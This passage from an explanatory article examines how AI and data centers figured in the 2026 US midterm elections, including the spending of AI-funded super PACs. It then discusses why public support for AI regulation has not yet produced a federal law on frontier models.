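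It is even harder to tell whether AI helped Democrats win Congress. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told the *Newsweek* event that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%.

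An issue that few people put first can still decide a close race. Suppose that 3% of voters care most about data centers, as in the NBC poll, and that a candidate's position wins over a fifth of them from the opponent. The margin between the candidates would change by

3% × 20% × 2 = 1.2 percentage points,

because each of those voters takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. That could have changed a few results, but not the whole election.

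Election results are mixed. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Greg Abbott, the Republican who lost in Texas, had also become more skeptical of them by election day. Reason cites an analysis of advertising in which Democrats who emphasized data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the ads no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have run these ads mostly in districts that were hard for them to win.

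In the closest races, most Republicans backed by AI money from either network lost. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans lost in many places that year, though, so the defeats don't prove that voters punish candidates for taking AI money.

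Win rates would be weak evidence even if the committees had done well, because a committee can raise its rate by backing favorites. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that served as a model for the AI ones, claimed to have backed the winner about 92% of the time. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

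### Why is there still no federal law?

Broad public support for regulation has not produced a binding federal law on frontier models. The simplest explanation is that voters care more about other issues. According to Navigator Research, Americans want Congress to pay more attention to AI but still rank it below inflation and the economy. A senator who ignores a view that 80% of voters hold can still win reelection if hardly any of them base their vote on it.

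Low priority alone is not a full explanation, because Congress passes many laws that few voters have heard of. It probably matters mainly because company lobbyists, or a super PAC's threat to spend millions in a primary, can have more influence when the public isn't watching. But lobbying doesn't always succeed. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws despite industry opposition to some of their earlier bills. All three are Democratic states, where a bill doesn't need 60% of the senators or Trump's signature.

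Preemption is a more specific obstacle. According to the article on Lieu's site, both networks support some guardrails and agree in part on protecting children online. Leading the Future wants a federal law to replace state rules, while Public First Action opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards. A poll question about "more regulation" doesn't capture this disagreement, because people on both sides can answer yes. Representatives of the 80% who support safety rules in a survey can therefore still reject each other's bills.

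The public also distrusts the people most likely to write the rules. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought regulations the industry drafted would mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. Navigator found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry.
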